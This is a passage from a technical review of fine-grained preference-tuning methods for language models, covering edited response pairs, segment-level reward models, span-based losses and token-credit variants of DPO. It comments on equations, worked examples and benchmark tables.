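On such a pair, APO-down starts by lowering the probability of everything in the original response, including the sentences that the annotator never criticised, and does nothing to raise the probability of the correction. The gap between the two responses widens only because the correction does not fall with the rest. APO-down and APO-zero both push less once a response's probability has moved far from where it started, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest makes training more stable.

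Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive's loss, like DPO's, can fall without the winner becoming more likely. For example, if the winner's log-probability stays at −10 while the loser's falls to −30, the loss drops to 0.127. They propose replacing the model's probability for the loser with a weighted average of that probability and the reference model's. This average cannot fall to zero, so eventually the loss can only fall further if the winner's probability rises. They prove that, if each training step lowers this loss, the winner keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability. The paper doesn't test the method on pairs that differ by one edit.

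### Revisions by GPT-4-turbo

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also ran the largest comparison of revised and judged pairs. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They then told GPT-4-turbo to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy everything that needed no correction. No human feedback went into the revisions. Each revision was paired with its original and labeled as the preferred response. They discarded revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much, which left 29,000 pairs. They call the method Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

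Three other datasets built from the same prompts served as comparisons. In the first, GPT-4-turbo judged which of two Llama answers was better. The second used existing, already judged answers from other models, and about 80% of the winners came from models weaker than Llama. In the third, the winner was an answer that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch.

They trained Llama for 18 passes over each dataset with each loss and tested it after every pass on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The untrained model scored 41.45%. The table shows the best gain at any of the 18 tests, in percentage points:

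| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down | Fine-tuning on winners only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision against Llama's answer | 0.55 | 7.65 | −1.05 | 0.65 |
| Two Llama answers, judged | 4.00 | 4.65 | 3.65 | 0.65 |
| Two answers by other models, judged | 1.10 | 0.80 | 2.70 | −1.95 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer against Llama's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −6.50 | 2.45 |

Revisions gave the largest gain, 7.65 points, compared with 4.65 for judged pairs of the model's own answers. They also did far better than fresh answers by the same strong model, so the quality of the winner cannot fully explain the gain. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues credit the closer match between the two texts, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn.

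The lead is less solid than the headline figures make it look. Taking the best of 18 tests favours whichever run fluctuates most. The best average over the 18 tests was 2.93 points for revisions and 1.60 for the judged pairs. On a later version of the benchmark, the best gains were 5.95 for revisions and 5.35 for the judged pairs. DPO on revisions reached 5.05, so the choice between DPO and APO-zero mattered much less. Just over half of the 7.65-point gain came from one set of trivia questions, while the score on MMLU, the second-largest set, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

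The judged pairs also did better on AlpacaEval, where an LLM judge compares answers without knowing the correct one. They raised the score by up to 7.63 points, compared with up to 5.08 for revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trust MixEval-Hard more because its questions have known answers. That is reasonable for factual questions, but preference tuning is meant to produce answers that people like, and neither benchmark had people rate the answers.

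GPT-4-turbo's revisions also changed far more than a single edit would. The winner and loser shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, compared with 39% for two independent answers by Llama. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about pairs that differ in one sentence.

### Why APO-down won in one study and failed in the other

CH-Wang and colleagues describe APO-down as well suited to pairs with a clear contrast, but on the GPT-4-turbo revisions it was the only loss that, even at its best, left the model worse than before. The answers also grew by about 2,560 characters on average. No study has tested why the description and the result disagree, so the explanations below are inferences.

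The choice of rewriter most likely explains the difference. GPT-4-turbo was much stronger than the model in training, so its revisions were worth moving towards. In the span study the model revised its own answers, so the winners may have been only a little better than what it could already write. The judged pairs of Llama's own answers were similar in this respect, and on those pairs APO-down's best result was nearly as good as APO-zero's and its average was better (1.60 points against 0.02).

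The starting point also differed, because CH-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the final versions in the improvement chains before training it on revision pairs. Most winners in stepwise pairs are unfinished versions that still contain faults, so the fine-tuned model's own outputs might well be better. CH-Wang and colleagues also suspect that some intermediate versions are worse than the originals, because a half-edited text can be inconsistent in style or purpose. In either case, a loss that raises the winners' probability would do harm, which could explain why APO-down won on stepwise pairs. Two results weaken this explanation. The fine-tuned model had a human Elo score of 1377, no better than the base model's 1383, and APO-down also won on full-rewrite pairs, whose winners are the final versions.

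Another possible explanation is the amount of training. At 16 pairs per update, 18 passes over 29,000 revisions take about 33,000 updates, compared with about 325 for one pass over the stepwise pairs. APO-down lowers the probability of the model's own text at every step, so the damage might build up only over many updates. The choice of APO-down could also be partly luck, since the team chose among four losses and five learning rates and reports no validation scores for the losing combinations. A developer who uses the method should rerun that comparison rather than adopt the same loss.

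The Elo results are a fair comparison of complete recipes, because the A/B model and the revision models each used the loss that worked best for them. They do not isolate the effect of the pairs, because the revision models also had a different loss and an extra fine-tuning stage.

### Losses built for edited text

The earliest loss designed for this kind of data was for models that describe images. For *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had annotators correct false statements in about 1,400 responses, with an average of 2.65 corrected segments per response. Their variant of DPO weights each corrected token five times as heavily as an unchanged one. In a human check of 146 answers, 65.1% contained a false statement before preference tuning, 57.5% after plain DPO and 55.5% after the weighted variant. The last two figures differ by about three answers. Plain DPO did not collapse even though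 the pairs differed in only a few places, so training on similar pairs risks displacement but does not always cause it.

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) covers translations that people have corrected. One of its losses combines a term that directly raises the probability of the corrected text with a term that aims for a fixed gap between the two texts, so the pressure on the loser ends once training reaches that gap. Adding a direct push on the winner is a common remedy for displacement, but Cho and colleagues warn that it can dominate training. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the added term pushes the winner at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and the result is close to ordinary fine-tuning on the winners.

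Lai and colleagues' loss, TD-DPO, changes only the weights on the loser's tokens, halving them in stretches of text that the winner shares and doubling them elsewhere. On words before the edit, the winner's upward push therefore outweighs the loser's downward one, which protects the shared text. When Qwen2.5-7B was the starting model, a human expert judged that 92.9% of replies to 182 test prompts did not go along with the child's mistake, compared with 87.9% after plain DPO. Repetition fell to 0.3%. Giving shared tokens almost no weight made the results worse, which suggests that these tokens help to keep the model stable.

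The team also tested whether minimal edits helped by generating the pairs again without asking the rewriter for small changes. All five losses did worse, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. That is two to eight prompts out of 182, so the evidence is consistent but weak.

The main method in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* trains only on the corrected span, which averages fewer than two tokens. A KL penalty keeps the text between the edits close to what the original model would write. The method needs no rejected response, and no term in its loss is designed to lower the probability of any response. The task was to follow instructions about how to reason, such as which language to use. A 32-billion-parameter model followed these instructions 13% of the time before training and 87% after training on a fixed set of edits. Fine-tuning on the full text of the same corrected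 answers reached 40%.

This loss depends heavily on good corrections because it treats each corrected span as the right answer. If a small rewriter replaces one false claim with another, this loss trains the model to write the new false claim, whereas a preference pair teaches it a doubtful ordering of two bad texts. Some corrections are also harder to check than others. It is much easier to check whether a model followed an instruction to reason in Chinese than whether a rewrite resolved an annotator's complaint that a paragraph lacks depth.

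## Rewarding and penalising the marked segments directly

Developers can also train on the marks without rewriting anything. They can train reward models to reproduce the annotators' marks, then run reinforcement learning against those models. More simply, they can apply a loss directly to the marked words, raising the probability of liked passages and lowering that of disliked ones. Neither method depends on a rewriter repairing each fault correctly. But the model has to find better text by itself, because a red mark on the fridge advice in A3 does not supply the right advice.

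### A reward model for each type of error

Wu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune T5-large. They trained three reward models, one for each category of error, on the marks from about 2,850 responses. All three use Longformer, a network that processes long texts but doesn't generate text.

| Reward model | Unit it scores | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (also repetition and incoherence) | sub-sentence | 7,379 with an error, 8,059 without | +1 or −1 |
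| Facts | sentence | 1,600 with an error, 3,411 without | +1 or −1 |
| Completeness | whole response | 6,821 pairs of responses | any number |

A sub-sentence counted as faulty if any marked span overlapped it. The team ignored relevance marks shorter than five words, because most of them covered very little information or came from workers being very strict.

The team used the corrected responses that workers had written to train the completeness model. They matched each part of a corrected response to the passage sentence it most resembled, and did the same for four new responses from the language model. In each pair of new responses, the winner was the one that drew on more of the same passage sentences as the corrected response.

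For comparison, the team trained a fourth reward model on the workers' A/B rankings, which gave 14,981 pairs after dropping ties. At six minutes per question, each kind of feedback took roughly 285 hours of annotation. The table compares each model's accuracy on held-out data with the score from always guessing the more common label, calculated from the label counts in the training data.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Always guessing the commoner label |
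|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 69.6% | about 52% |
| Facts | 77.8% | about 68% |
| Completeness | 70.9% | 50% |
| Overall preference | 57.2% | 50% |

The preference model was barely more accurate than chance. The facts model had the highest accuracy, but two-thirds of sentences contain no factual error, so it beat always guessing "no error" by only about ten points. The completeness model probably also had an easier test than the preference model, since its pairs were ranked by an automatic matching rule instead of a person's overall verdict.

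Wu and colleagues also read 20 of the relevance model's mistakes. All of them concerned background information, which some workers had accepted and others had marked as irrelevant. The facts model did worst on sentences that heavily paraphrased the passages.

### The reward for the bread responses

During reinforcement learning, the reward for a segment arrives at its last token. Each token also carries a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

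$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, and $k$ runs over the three reward models. $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that model $k$ gives to the $j$-th segment of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)$ equals 1 if the segment ends at token $t$ and 0 otherwise. In the penalty, $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is everything before it. Wu and colleagues set β to 0.3, so a token whose probability has doubled since the start of training receives a penalty of 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

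The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The table applies them to the two bread responses, without the drift penalty. It assumes that the reward models' outputs match the annotator's marks and that the completeness score is +1 for A and −1 for B, which never explains staling. Commas split some sentences into two or three sub-sentences, each with its own relevance reward.

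| Segment | Relevance | Facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (2 sub-sentences) | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.1 |
| A2 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| A3 (2 sub-sentences, false) | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| A4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| A5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| End of A, completeness | | | +0.3 |
| **Response A** | | | **+3.9** |
| B1 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| B2 (2 sub-sentences, off-topic) | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| B3 (3 sub-sentences) | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
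| B4 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| B5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| End of B, completeness | | | −0.3 |
| **Response B** | | | **+3.4** |

The reward separates the good sentences from the bad ones within each response, but A has the higher total and the annotator chose B. For that annotator the fridge advice outweighed everything else, and fixed weights can't express how harmful a particular error is. The false sentence A3 earns a small positive reward because it is on topic and contains a comma. A true sentence of the same shape would still earn more, 1.1, and training depends on how a sentence's reward compares with the rewards for others the model could have written.

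The model can also raise its reward by writing more, because every true and relevant sentence adds to the total.

### How the rewards reach the words

Wu and colleagues trained the model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far one update can change the model. The language model writes a response and the reward models score it. A separate network, the value model, predicts after each token how much reward is still to come. PPO then calculates an advantage for each token, which measures how much better things went than the value model predicted:

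$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} (\gamma\lambda)^{t'-t}\,\big(r_{t'} + \gamma V(s_{t'+1}) - V(s_{t'})\big)$$

$V(s_{t'})$ is the predicted remaining reward just before token $t'$, and $T$ is the last token. The term in large brackets is the surprise at token $t'$, which is the reward received plus the new prediction, minus the old one. The constants γ and λ determine how much a later surprise counts towards an earlier token's advantage. Tokens with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

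The best setting for λ was 0.95 with segment rewards and 0.99 with the preference reward. If γ is 1, a surprise 50 tokens later counts for about 8% of its size when λ is 0.95 and 61% when λ is 0.99. With segment rewards, the penalty for A3 therefore mostly affects the words of A3 and those shortly before it. A single reward at the end of the response has to influence words much further back, so it needs the larger λ, which also adds more noise from unrelated sentences.

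### The same total reward, delivered sentence by sentence

One of the study's experiments isolates the benefit of timing. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, to continue web texts that often provoke toxic output. The reward came from Perspective, a program that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Its developers had trained it on millions of human ratings, but nobody marked spans for this experiment.

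The baseline received one reward per text, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. The other version received a reward after each sentence, equal to the score before that sentence minus the score after it. If a text's score goes from 0 to 0.1, then 0.5, then 0.4 as it grows, the three rewards are −0.1, −0.4 and +0.1. They add up to −0.4, while the baseline's reward would be 0.6. The two totals always differ by the same constant, so both versions reward the same behaviour, but at different times.

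The team sampled four continuations per prompt, took the most toxic one and averaged these scores over the prompts:

| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a larger language model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Sentence rewards cut toxicity by well over half and hardly affected fluency, and toxicity also fell faster during training. The theoretical result that the number of segments hardly matters for summed scores applies to algorithms designed to recover each step's reward from the totals. PPO does this only roughly, through its value model, so the gain need not contradict the theory.

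The same program supplied the reward and the test score, so the experiment measures how well each version optimised the scorer, and people might rate the texts differently. The texts were also at most 48 tokens long. But the comparison is better controlled than most in this field, because the sentence rewards use the same standard of quality as the single reward.

### What segment rewards did for long answers

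The question-answering experiment used the human marks. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned T5-large on 1,000 human-written answers, then ran PPO with either the three segment-level reward models or the preference reward model. They also trained a model on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Each answer took about 15 minutes to write.

The workers who had given the training feedback marked errors in the models' answers to 200 test questions. The segment-trained model made the fewest factual errors. It also produced less irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text than the preference-trained model, which got worse on this measure during reinforcement learning. The segment-trained model improved very little on irrelevance, so most of the gain was in factual accuracy.

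The workers also compared answers side by side for completeness and overall quality. The last column of the table shows the probability, excluding ties, of a split at least this uneven if the workers had no real preference.

| Comparison with the segment-trained model | Segment-trained better | Tie | Worse | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness, against the model before reinforcement learning | 46 | 131 | 23 | about 1% |
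| Completeness, against the model trained on all human-written answers | 44 | 122 | 34 | about 31% |
| Completeness, against the preference-trained model | 39 | 142 | 19 | about 1% |
| Overall quality, against the preference-trained model | 61 | 90 | 49 | about 29% |

On overall quality, the segment-trained model won 30.5% of the comparisons and lost 24.5%, or 61 wins and 49 losses. If the raters had no real preference, these 110 decided comparisons would behave like coin tosses, with 55 wins on average and a standard deviation of √110/2, or 5.2. The 61 wins are just over one standard deviation above that average. The 95% interval for the model's share of decided comparisons runs from about 46% to 65%, so the result is compatible with no advantage and also with a sizeable one.

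Wu and colleagues reasonably stress that their model was competitive on overall human preference, which the preference reward model had learned to predict. The evidence that their model's answers are more factual and complete is stronger than the evidence that people prefer them overall, perhaps because the errors it avoided were often too small to decide a comparison of two short texts.

Marking segments also took less time than writing more answers. The model trained on all 3,853 human-written answers needed about 960 hours of writing, whereas the segment-trained model needed about 535 hours, 250 to write its first 1,000 answers and 285 to mark segments. The segment-trained model made fewer factual errors than the other model and scored higher on completeness, though the difference in completeness could be due to chance.

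### Reward models that pull against each other

An answer can be relevant but incomplete, or complete but padded. Wu and colleagues found that the rewards for relevance, facts and completeness competed during training. Relevance rose quickly in the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell at first and then rose. The researchers also removed the reward models one at a time to find out what each contributed. The relevance and facts columns show the share of segments that the reward models classified as error-free, and the completeness column shows the average score.

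| Reward models used in training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 97 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Facts and completeness | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Relevance and completeness | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Relevance and facts | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the answers grew towards the 200-token limit as the language model copied large parts of the passages. Without the facts model, the language model answered directly, stopped drawing on the passages and invented more information. Removing the completeness model had the mildest effect. The answers were concise and mostly accurate but left out useful information.

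The reward values help explain why responses grew longer. With all three reward models, about 82% of sentences on the test set passed the facts check, so the average facts reward per sentence was 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.18), or about 0.32. Only about 51% of sub-sentences passed the relevance check, so the average relevance reward was close to zero. Adding text therefore tended to increase the total facts reward, and the relevance reward was the main limit on length.

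A developer can use this conflict to control the model's output by changing the reward weights. When Wu and colleagues lowered the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.3 to 0.2, the average length rose from 75 to 99 to 110, and the share of sentences that passed the facts check rose from 76% to 82% to 86%. Developers can't make this adjustment with a single preference score. But they have to choose the weights, and the team found theirs by searching over combinations on this one task.

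Separate reward models also need many marks per category. The 2025 span study has only about 260 ticks per reason for disliking a span, compared with 7,379 faulty sub-sentences for Wu and colleagues' relevance model. A developer using the 2025 dataset would have to merge the reasons into a few broad groups. The reward models may also need new marks whenever the language model changes substantially. Wu and colleagues did not use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers because they thought models trained on T5-large's output might not transfer.

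### Training on error spans without a reward model

Translation offers a large supply of human marks that already exists. Each year, the Workshop on Machine Translation has professional translators mark the errors in the output of the best systems, with a category and a severity for each span. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from others’ mistakes*, turned these evaluation marks into training data. Their method, Training with Annotations (TWA), needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It applies a loss directly to each marked translation:

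$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TWA}} = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{correct start}} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{S} w_S \log\Big(1 - \prod_{t \in S} p_t\Big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gives token $t$ after the preceding text. The first sum covers the tokens before the first error and is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which trains the model to make them more likely. The second covers the error spans $S$. The product is the probability of the entire span, so the loss falls as the span becomes less likely. The weight $w_S$ depends on how severe the error is. Zhang and colleagues explain that on the scale the translators use, a major error counts 5, most minor errors 1 and a minor punctuation error 0.1.

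Correct tokens after the first error contribute nothing. They may be good text, but they follow a mistake, and raising their probability would teach the model how to carry on from a mistake it should not have made. Applied to response A, with the annotator's mark on the second half of A3, the method works like this:

| Words in response A | Effect of training |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 and "Put the loaf in the fridge," | more likely |
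| "because the cold slows staling" | less likely |
| A4 and A5 | no direct push |

The boundary of the mark matters here because the annotator highlighted only the false reason, so training would reinforce the bad advice before it. Marking the whole sentence would solve the problem.

A penalty is more selective when it applies to the whole span at once rather than to each token. Suppose the model gives the five words of "because the cold slows staling" these invented probabilities, treating each word as one token. The last two columns show how hard each penalty pushes down the model's score for a word, relative to "slows".

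| Word | Probability | Push with a separate penalty per word | Push with one penalty for the span |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| the | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| cold | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| slows | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| staling | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

A separate penalty on each word pushes its probability down in proportion to $p_t$, so it hits "the" and "staling" hardest, although neither is the mistake. The span penalty pushes in proportion to $1 - p_t$, so it concentrates on words for which the model had a likely alternative, such as "slows", which could have been "speeds". If the probability of "slows" drops from 0.5 to 0.05, the probability of the span falls from 0.17 to 0.017 and its loss from 0.19 to 0.02. The other words can stay as they were. This is probably what Zhang and colleagues mean when they describe TWA as learning flexibly what to penalise within a span. The most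 uncertain word is not always the mistake, so the method can still concentrate the penalty on a correct word.

Zhang and colleagues compared TWA with two other methods on English-to-German and Chinese-to-English translation: fine-tuning on only the better translations, and DPO on preference pairs built from the same data. TWA outperformed both on automatic measures of translation quality. The DPO result suggests that the marks contain information missing from whole-translation pairs. The experiments don't show how TWA would compare with pairs that differ by one edit, because the translators marked errors without correcting them.

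These marks are noisy. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that, in a set of translations from the 2023 workshop, the spans that two human annotators marked overlapped with an F1 score of at most 0.51. This means that roughly half of what one annotator marked went unmarked by the other. The annotators agreed more on major errors than on minor ones, so weighting spans by severity also gives the more reliable marks more influence.

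The severity scale may need adjusting for training. In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning with a reward for every token, set by the severity of the error span it belongs to, with the spans predicted by a separate model. Token-level rewards made training steadier than one reward per sentence did, and produced better translations in both automatic and human evaluation. But the standard severity weights did not work well as rewards, so the team had to design a new mapping from severities to rewards.

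TWA would be harder to apply to chatbot answers like those in the 2025 span study. Annotators in that study disliked several long passages per response, so the first disliked span often comes early, and TWA would not use any of the correct text after it. Translation errors are also usually short and have a fairly definite correction close to the original wording, whereas lowering the probability of a 79-word paragraph that "lacks depth" gives the model very little information about what to write instead.

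### A separate loss for liked and disliked segments

Liked spans can also contribute directly. *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2023) describes a form of DPO for models that answer questions about images. Each response consists of segments that annotators prefer, disprefer or consider neutral, and the loss scores each segment separately, without a second response to compare it with:

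$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(\beta k)\right]$$

For a preferred segment, $k$ is Δ, the change in its log-probability since training began, given everything before it. For a dispreferred segment, $k$ is −Δ. Neutral segments do not contribute to the loss. With β = 0.1, a preferred segment has a loss of 0.598 if its log-probability has risen by 2 and 0.798 if it has fallen by 2. A drop in a preferred segment's probability always increases this loss, whereas ordinary DPO can reduce its loss while the preferred response becomes less likely.

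The loss lowers the probability of disliked segments without indicating what should replace them, so the replacements may be no better. Yu and colleagues, who collected corrections instead of marks, object that a model cannot learn where the boundary lies without seeing the right version. With the marks from the 2025 span study, about nine in ten updates would only train the model on what to avoid.

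### Heavier weights for corrected words

When people correct the text, a developer has both the error and its replacement, and can give those words more weight than the rest. Yu and colleagues' method, RLHF-V, uses the DPO loss but replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average over its tokens:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{unchanged}} \log p_t + \gamma \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{corrected}} \log p_t\Big]$$

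The weight γ is 5 and is unrelated to the γ in PPO. $N$ is the number of unchanged tokens plus 5 times the number of corrected ones, which keeps a response's length alone from changing its score. In a response with 76 unchanged and 10 corrected tokens, the corrected ones make up 12% of the text but receive 40% of the weight.

In plain DPO, the words before the first edit cancel between winner and loser. With the division by $N$, they cancel only if both texts have the same $N$. If the correction has 10 tokens and the mistake has 6, $N$ is 126 for the winner and 106 for the loser, so the shared opening words get a downward push about 4% as strong as the push on each corrected word in the winner.

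The weighting gave a small overall gain, but its effect varied by type of error. In the human check, fewer answers contained false statements about positions with the weighting than with plain DPO (7.5% vs. 11.6%), but more contained false numbers (14.4% vs. 11.6%). Most of the benefit seems to come from the corrections. Yu and colleagues report that 200 corrected responses reduced false statements by roughly as much as 2,200 A/B rankings from another project. The other project's data could explain part of the difference in the amount of data needed, since the team did not collect rankings on its own responses.

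Weighting brought a clearer benefit for the therapist models that Lai and colleagues trained with TD-DPO. The expert's judgements favoured TD-DPO over plain DPO by a wider margin for two other models than for Qwen2.5. The share of replies that did not go along with the child's mistake rose from 79.7% to 89.0% for a Chinese version of Llama 3 and from 81.3% to 90.7% for Yi-1.5, a gain of 17 test prompts in each case. Because all three models improved, chance is an unlikely explanation.

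Weighting may have helped more there because the replies were short and the edits were reliable. The replies were only 13 to 17 Chinese characters long, so one edit could decide whether a reply was acceptable. The edits were reliable because an expert with four years of experience in autism intervention had removed the roughly 9% of pairs that broke the clinical rules. A program finds the changed words by comparing the two texts, so no one has to mark spans once a trustworthy edit exists.

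### Penalties that teach a model to say less

A model penalised for errors can avoid the penalties by making fewer claims, a problem Wu and colleagues met when they removed the completeness reward. Researchers have also returned to reinforcement learning on segments to address this problem. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Beyond Saying Less* with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that describes images and sometimes mentions objects that are not there.

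Their method splits each description into sub-sentences and scores each one by the objects it mentions. It penalises any sub-sentence that mentions an object absent from the image, even if the sub-sentence also names real objects. A sub-sentence that mentions no object receives a small penalty for being uninformative. Any other sub-sentence receives a reward for each real object it names for the first time, and a smaller one for repeats. If the image shows a dog on a rug but no cat, "A black dog sits on a rug" receives a reward and "and a cat watches it" receives a penalty.

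Every token in a sub-sentence receives that score as its advantage, so the method needs no value model and a later error cannot lower the credit for an earlier true statement. The drawback, as with narrow marks in TWA, is that if an early phrase leads the model into a mistake, the penalty falls only on the mistake.

The table compares several ways of training the same model. The score combines the share of mentioned objects that are in the image with the share of the image's objects that the description mentions. Higher scores are better. AMBER and MS COCO are two sets of test images.

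| Training | AMBER | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 |
| DPO on preference pairs | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO), one reward per response | 69.9 | 66.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, one reward per sub-sentence | 82.8 | 79.6 |

Training with one reward per response made the model worse. It made fewer false claims, but the average number of facts in a detailed description fell from 41.6 to 31.7. Training with sub-sentence rewards improved the model, almost entirely because it said more. On AMBER, coverage rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of false objects hardly changed (4.9% before training and 4.8% after).

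Long and colleagues also tried other reward units, but sub-sentences worked best. Penalising the whole response for its error rate cut that rate to 4% but sharply reduced coverage. Rewarding the whole response for both accuracy and coverage raised the error rate to 17%. Scoring individual objects made training unstable.

A language model produced the labels, rather than annotators marking responses. It recorded whether each of 160 kinds of object appeared in each of 5,000 images, for a total of 800,000 labels. People then checked 30 random labels for each kind of object, and the team revised the instructions and repeated the check until a sample contained no errors. An error-free sample of 30 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% for that object.

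Because the labels record every object as present or absent, the method can reward each correct mention as well as penalise each false one. Human span marks rarely show which text is correct, so a developer who wants to train on them in this way would have to ask annotators to approve good sentences explicitly, or check the unmarked ones in some other way.

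## Locating faults without human marks

Human marks are worth paying for only if software cannot locate the same faults more cheaply. Some methods infer from A/B rankings alone which words influenced the choice, while others have a language model mark the faulty passages.

### Credits for single tokens

Plain DPO counts every token equally when it adds up how far training has shifted the probability of a response. Several methods from 2026 replace that sum with a weighted one:

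$$\Delta_c(y) = \sum_t c_t\,\big(\log p_t - \log p_t^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the model in training gives token $t$, $p_t^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for it, and $c_t$ is the token's credit. Plain DPO sets every $c_t$ to 1. For the bread pair, good credits would be large for "because the cold slows staling" in response A and small for the correct explanation in A1. The training data records only that B beat A, so the credits have to be computed from the model itself.

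Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, take them from the training run itself. The term in brackets, multiplied by β, acts as a reward for each token. Its size shows how far the rankings have moved that token so far. If thousands of pairs push a word the same way, the size grows, and if they push it in opposite directions, it stays small. A large value can also be noise, especially where the reference model was unsure which word came next. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a given amount of signal, the weighted total is least noisy when

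$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the token's true reward and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise in its estimate. Two tokens with a reward of 0.2 and noise variances of 0.1 and 0.4 would get credits in the ratio 4 to 1. Nobody can observe the true values, so a small network computes each credit from the estimated reward and from the reference model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spread its probability over possible next words.

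The method recomputes the credits at every step because they keep changing. Of the 20% of tokens with the most credit early in one run, only about a third were still in the top 20% at the end. A version that froze the credits after the first 4% of training gained little over plain DPO.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, use the model as a judge. They show it both responses and ask for a one-token verdict, "A" or "B". They then measure the attention on each token, which is how much that token feeds into the model's computation of the verdict. They repeat this with the responses swapped and average the results. A token's weight is its share of the attention multiplied by the length of the response. In one of their datasets, the token with the most attention in a preferred response held about 9% of the attention on average, so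 in a typical preferred response of 357 tokens it would count about 33 times as much as an average token.

The tokens with the highest credit included "Yes", "No", "False" and fragments of negations such as "doesn". Such words often give the answer to a factual question, but the false fridge advice contains none of them. Huang and colleagues also asked the model to split each response into parts and score each part from 1 to 5. The model often failed to reproduce the text accurately, so only 10,111 of the 59,876 training pairs were usable. The model trained on those pairs still did better than the attention version on one of three tests and came close on the other two. This suggests that explicit judgements about passages can be more useful per pair than attention, though the model trained on them also made five passes over its data instead of one.

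Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, change only the penalty on the loser. For each token in the rejected response, they calculate which change to the model's parameters would make that token more likely. If a similar change would also make the winner more likely, penalising the token would damage something useful, so the method shrinks its penalty. In the bread pair, this might protect A4, which recommends a hot oven, because B3 recommends toasting. The credit is

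$$c_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'} |s_{t'}|}\right)$$

where $s_t$ measures how well the two changes align, using either the winner of the same pair or the average winner in the dataset, whichever aligns better. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the credit lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore keeps at most about three-quarters of its usual penalty. Some of the benefit could come from this weaker push on the loser, but random or uniform credits with the same average did worse. Calculating the credits for about 209,000 pairs took 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

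### What the credits gained

The first two methods in the table started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GAW-PO started from a version of Olmo 3 7B that had not yet been preference-tuned. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to one from a version of GPT-4. In MT-Bench, an LLM judge scores answers out of ten.

| Method and test | Plain DPO | With token credits |
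|---|---|---|
| Se-DPO, AlpacaEval 2 | 40.8% | 50.6% |
| Se-DPO, Arena-Hard | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| Se-DPO, MT-Bench | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Attention, AlpacaEval adjusted for length | 49.0% | 60.8% |
| Attention, Arena-Hard | 54.0% | 52.1% |
| Attention, MT-Bench | 6.7 | 7.2 |
| GAW-PO, average of 11 benchmarks | 41.0% | 42.0% |

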